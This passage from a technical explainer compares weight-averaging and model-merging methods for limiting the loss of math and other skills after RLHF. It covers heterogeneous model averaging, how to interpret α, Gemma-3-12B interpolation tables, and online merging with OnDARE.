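Their method, *heterogeneous model averaging* (HMA), gives each part its own ratio. It keeps the average of the ratios fixed at α and searches for the ratios that give the highest reward. To avoid another round of reinforcement learning, the team sampled about 2,000 high-scoring responses from the trained policy and chose the ratios that made those responses most probable. With three parts, the search adjusts only three ratios, which limits how far it can overfit to the reward. Splitting the network into six or nine parts gave slightly worse results, because reward rose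 but reading comprehension fell.

In the team's curves, HMA did better than plain averaging for rejection sampling, DPO and PPO. The team also applied HMA at α = 0.2 to two finished Zephyr models, with GPT-4 judging chat quality. The table gives scores before and after. The win rate is the share of the model's responses to AlpacaEval 2.0 chat prompts that the judge preferred to GPT-4's own.

| Model | Win rate | Reading (F1) | Common sense | Translation (BLEU) |
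|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 8.10% → 9.32% | 37.47 → 38.93 | 66.34 → 66.55 | 36.55 → 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% → 11.5% | 41.15 → 42.45 | 66.3 → 66.4 | 38.09 → 38.71 |

Every score rose, but most of the gains were small. The team tested only one value of α, citing a limited budget for GPT-4 judging, so the table doesn't show whether HMA beat plain averaging by this measure. It also omits GSM8K, where the same Zephyr-7B model had lost almost two-thirds of its score.

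HMA sets its ratios without measuring the skill the developer wants to keep, which makes it easy to apply. Tuning the ratios on one such skill may fail to protect others. When the researchers used an existing method, AdaMerging, to tune all 26 layers' ratios on reading comprehension, the merged model did poorly on common-sense questions. Ratios tuned on GSM8K likewise might not protect code.

### What α = 0.2 means

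Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which they say consistently reduces the alignment tax without hurting alignment performance. In their formula, α is the weight on the model after RLHF, so their recommended average is 80% the model from before RLHF.

This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim about alignment. A model only a fifth of the way from the starting model to the trained one should have lost much of its reward gain, and the paper's own curves show that averaging generally lowers the reward. Yet the Zephyr win rate rose. The reward may climb quickly at small α and then flatten. Or the experiments may have used the ratio the other way around, with 20% for the old model, though this isn't stated in the paper.

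In the simple model above, α = 0.2 keeps 20% of the reward gain and 4% of the damage, while α = 0.8 keeps 80% of the gain and 64% of the damage. A developer who wants to follow the recommendation should test both values and check which model the merging software applies α to, since some tools may define it the opposite way.

### Math scores along the line between two models

Hu and colleagues merged pretrained models with the instruction-tuned versions released by the models' developers, and measured math accuracy across the full range of mixing proportions. The two models in each pair differ by all of the training after pretraining, not only RLHF. They mostly used spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, but plain averaging gave similar results.

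The table shows some of their results for Gemma-3-12B, a Google model. MATH Level 5 contains the hardest problems in the MATH collection. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question, covering 14 subjects. ToxiGen measures safety, and a higher score means a safer model.

| α (share of the instruction-tuned model) | MATH Level 5 | IFEval | MMLU-Pro | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
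| 0 | 16.3 | 19.4 | 42.4 | 43.2 |
| 0.2 | 26.6 | 26.6 | 43.9 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 43.0 | 47.5 | 44.1 | 43.3 |
| 0.8 | 52.9 | 67.1 | 42.1 | 58.1 |
| 0.9 | 55.1 | 76.2 | 41.4 | 58.2 |
| 1 | 55.8 | 77.1 | 39.8 | 86.4 |

Here the trained model is much better at math than the older one, so merging the two lowers math accuracy at every ratio. Averaging protects the abilities that were stronger in the earlier model, so a developer whose post-training included a lot of math should not expect it to protect math accuracy.

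The math column still shows how accuracy falls as the weaker model gets more weight. When the weaker model had 10% of the weight, accuracy fell by 2% of the gap between the two models. At 20% it fell by 7% of the gap, and at 50% by 33%. Losses proportional to the weight would have been 10%, 20% and 50%, and the square rule predicts 1%, 4% and 25%. The results are much closer to the square rule, which suggests that mixing a small share of a weaker model's weights into a model strong in math lowers its accuracy only slightly. If the same holds when chat training has damaged math, a small α would add some chat skill with little loss of accuracy.

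#### When the average beats both models

On MMLU-Pro, the best merge scored 44.3%. The paper reports this as a gain of more than four points over the instruction-tuned model, but the pretrained model was the better of the two originals, and the merge beat it by only 1.9 points. On MATH and IFEval, every merge of Gemma-3-12B in the table scored between the two original models.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, argue that an averaged model should normally perform between the two models it combines, because interpolating weights interpolates performance. The two findings are compatible if averaging works somewhat like combining two students' answers. On MMLU-Pro the original models were almost equally good and probably made different mistakes, so each could correct some of the other's. On MATH one was far better,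 and the other had little to add. Math after RLHF looks more like the MATH case when chat training has done serious damage.

Hu and colleagues found that the gains on MMLU-Pro grew with model size, while results for small models were more erratic and more sensitive to α. They suggest α = 0.5 as a general default. For Gemma-3-12B, that default would lower the MATH Level 5 score by almost 13 points and the IFEval score by 30, so it suits knowledge tests much better than math.

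#### One ratio, different losses

The scores in different columns also change at very different rates. With 10% of the old model mixed in, Gemma kept nearly all of its gains on math and instruction following but lost about two-thirds of its gain on ToxiGen. Qwen2.5-7B's ToxiGen score fell from 82.8 to 58.1 with the same mixture. Several Qwen merges scored slightly below the public pretrained model's 60.3, the lowest at 57.8, although Hu and colleagues say that no merged model is less safe than the pretrained one. A loss like this might not show up in a general reward score, so a developer should run safety tests on the merged model as well as on the two originals.

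Averaging also reduced the gains in instruction following more than the gains in math. At α = 0.7, Gemma kept 81% of its gain on MATH but only 62% on IFEval. An averaged model might therefore lose some math points because it doesn't box its answers, even on problems it can solve.

### A rough comparison with forward KL

The Meituan and Nanyang team did not test weight averaging on their Qwen3 models, but the simple model gives a rough idea of how it might have performed. Without protection, their 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost 13.8 points of math accuracy while gaining 54 points of chat reward. With forward KL, it lost 7.5 points while gaining 55.

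Under the square rule, an α of about 0.74 would limit the loss to 7.5 points and keep 40 points of the reward gain. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, matching forward KL's accuracy requires an α of about 0.52, which keeps 24 points of reward, compared with 45 for forward KL. By these estimates, the forward KL penalty is better than averaging at both model sizes.

The estimates assume that reward rises in proportion to α. Zephyr's MT-Bench score was still close to its peak at α = 0.5, so averaging might keep more reward than estimated. The forward KL run also needs stored math answers and extra computation at every step, while averaging could start from the finished, unprotected run. A developer can also combine the two methods by averaging a model trained with a KL penalty.

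### Merging at every training step

Lu and colleagues, on Alibaba's Qwen team, first tested one-time merges of a supervised model and the model after preference training. The merged models scored higher than the preference-trained model on a range of capability tests, and on average higher than the supervised model too. But their chat scores, on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, fell substantially. Raising β in DPO also improved capability scores and lowered chat scores.

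Their solution is to merge during training. They compute the change that supervised fine-tuning made to the pretrained model, τ = θ_SFT − θ_pre, and add a little of it at every step:

$$\theta^{(t)}=\theta^{(t-1)}+(1-w)\,F(\Delta\theta)+w\,F(\tau)$$

Δθ is the usual update from the optimizer, w is a small weight, and F keeps a random subset of the changes and sets the rest to zero. A second version keeps only the largest changes and drops any that have the opposite sign to a larger change to the same parameter. If the preference update raises a parameter by 0.03 and the supervised change lowers it by 0.01, the second version keeps the increase and drops the decrease.

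This formula pushes the policy further in the direction that supervised fine-tuning took, past the supervised model, rather than pulling it back. With w = 0.0001 and no parameters dropped, 1,000 steps would add 10% of τ. Hu and colleagues tested a similar push past the trained model. At α = 1.1, Gemma-3-12B still scored 55.1% on MATH Level 5, but at α = 2 it scored 0.6%, and its IFEval score fell from 75.4% to 10.3%. The total push therefore has to stay small, and a longer run needs a smaller w.

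Lu and colleagues trained Qwen and LLaMA models of up to 8 billion parameters on about 61,000 ranked pairs. They evaluated them on 12 capability tests, including three math tests (GSM8K among them) and four coding tests (HumanEval among them). They report that the random version, OnDARE, did better overall than one-time merging and other forms of regularization, on both the capability tests and the two chat tests. The result is encouraging because OnDARE is the only method here that its developers tested on several math and code benchmarks together. But the overall score can improve even if one skill gets worse, so it helps to look at the math and code scores separately.

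### Merging a chat model with a reasoning model

Some developers train one copy of a model for chat and another for math, then merge the two. Neither copy is the other's starting point, so the usual formula measures both from their common ancestor θ_b:

$$\theta=\theta_b+a\,(\theta_{\mathrm{chat}}-\theta_b)+b\,(\theta_{\mathrm{math}}-\theta_b)$$

With a = b = ½, the merged model is the plain average of the two models and includes half of each one's change from the ancestor. With a = b = 1, it includes both changes in full, but it is further from the ancestor than either copy, at weights that neither training run tested.

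Distance is a bigger problem when averaging two copies trained from the same ancestor than when averaging one copy with that ancestor. If the two copies move equally far from the ancestor in unrelated directions, they end up √2 times as far apart as each is from the ancestor. Since the damage to math grows with the square of the distance, a plain average of the two would lose twice as much math accuracy as an average of the chat copy with an equally math-strong ancestor. A developer can avoid some of this loss by training on chat from the math checkpoint, as in the Qwen3 runs, and averaging the result with that checkpoint.

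Choosing the starting model involves the same trade-off as choosing the reference for a KL penalty. Averaging with the supervised model can't restore math accuracy already lost in supervised fine-tuning, while averaging with an earlier checkpoint also removes some of what that fine-tuning taught.
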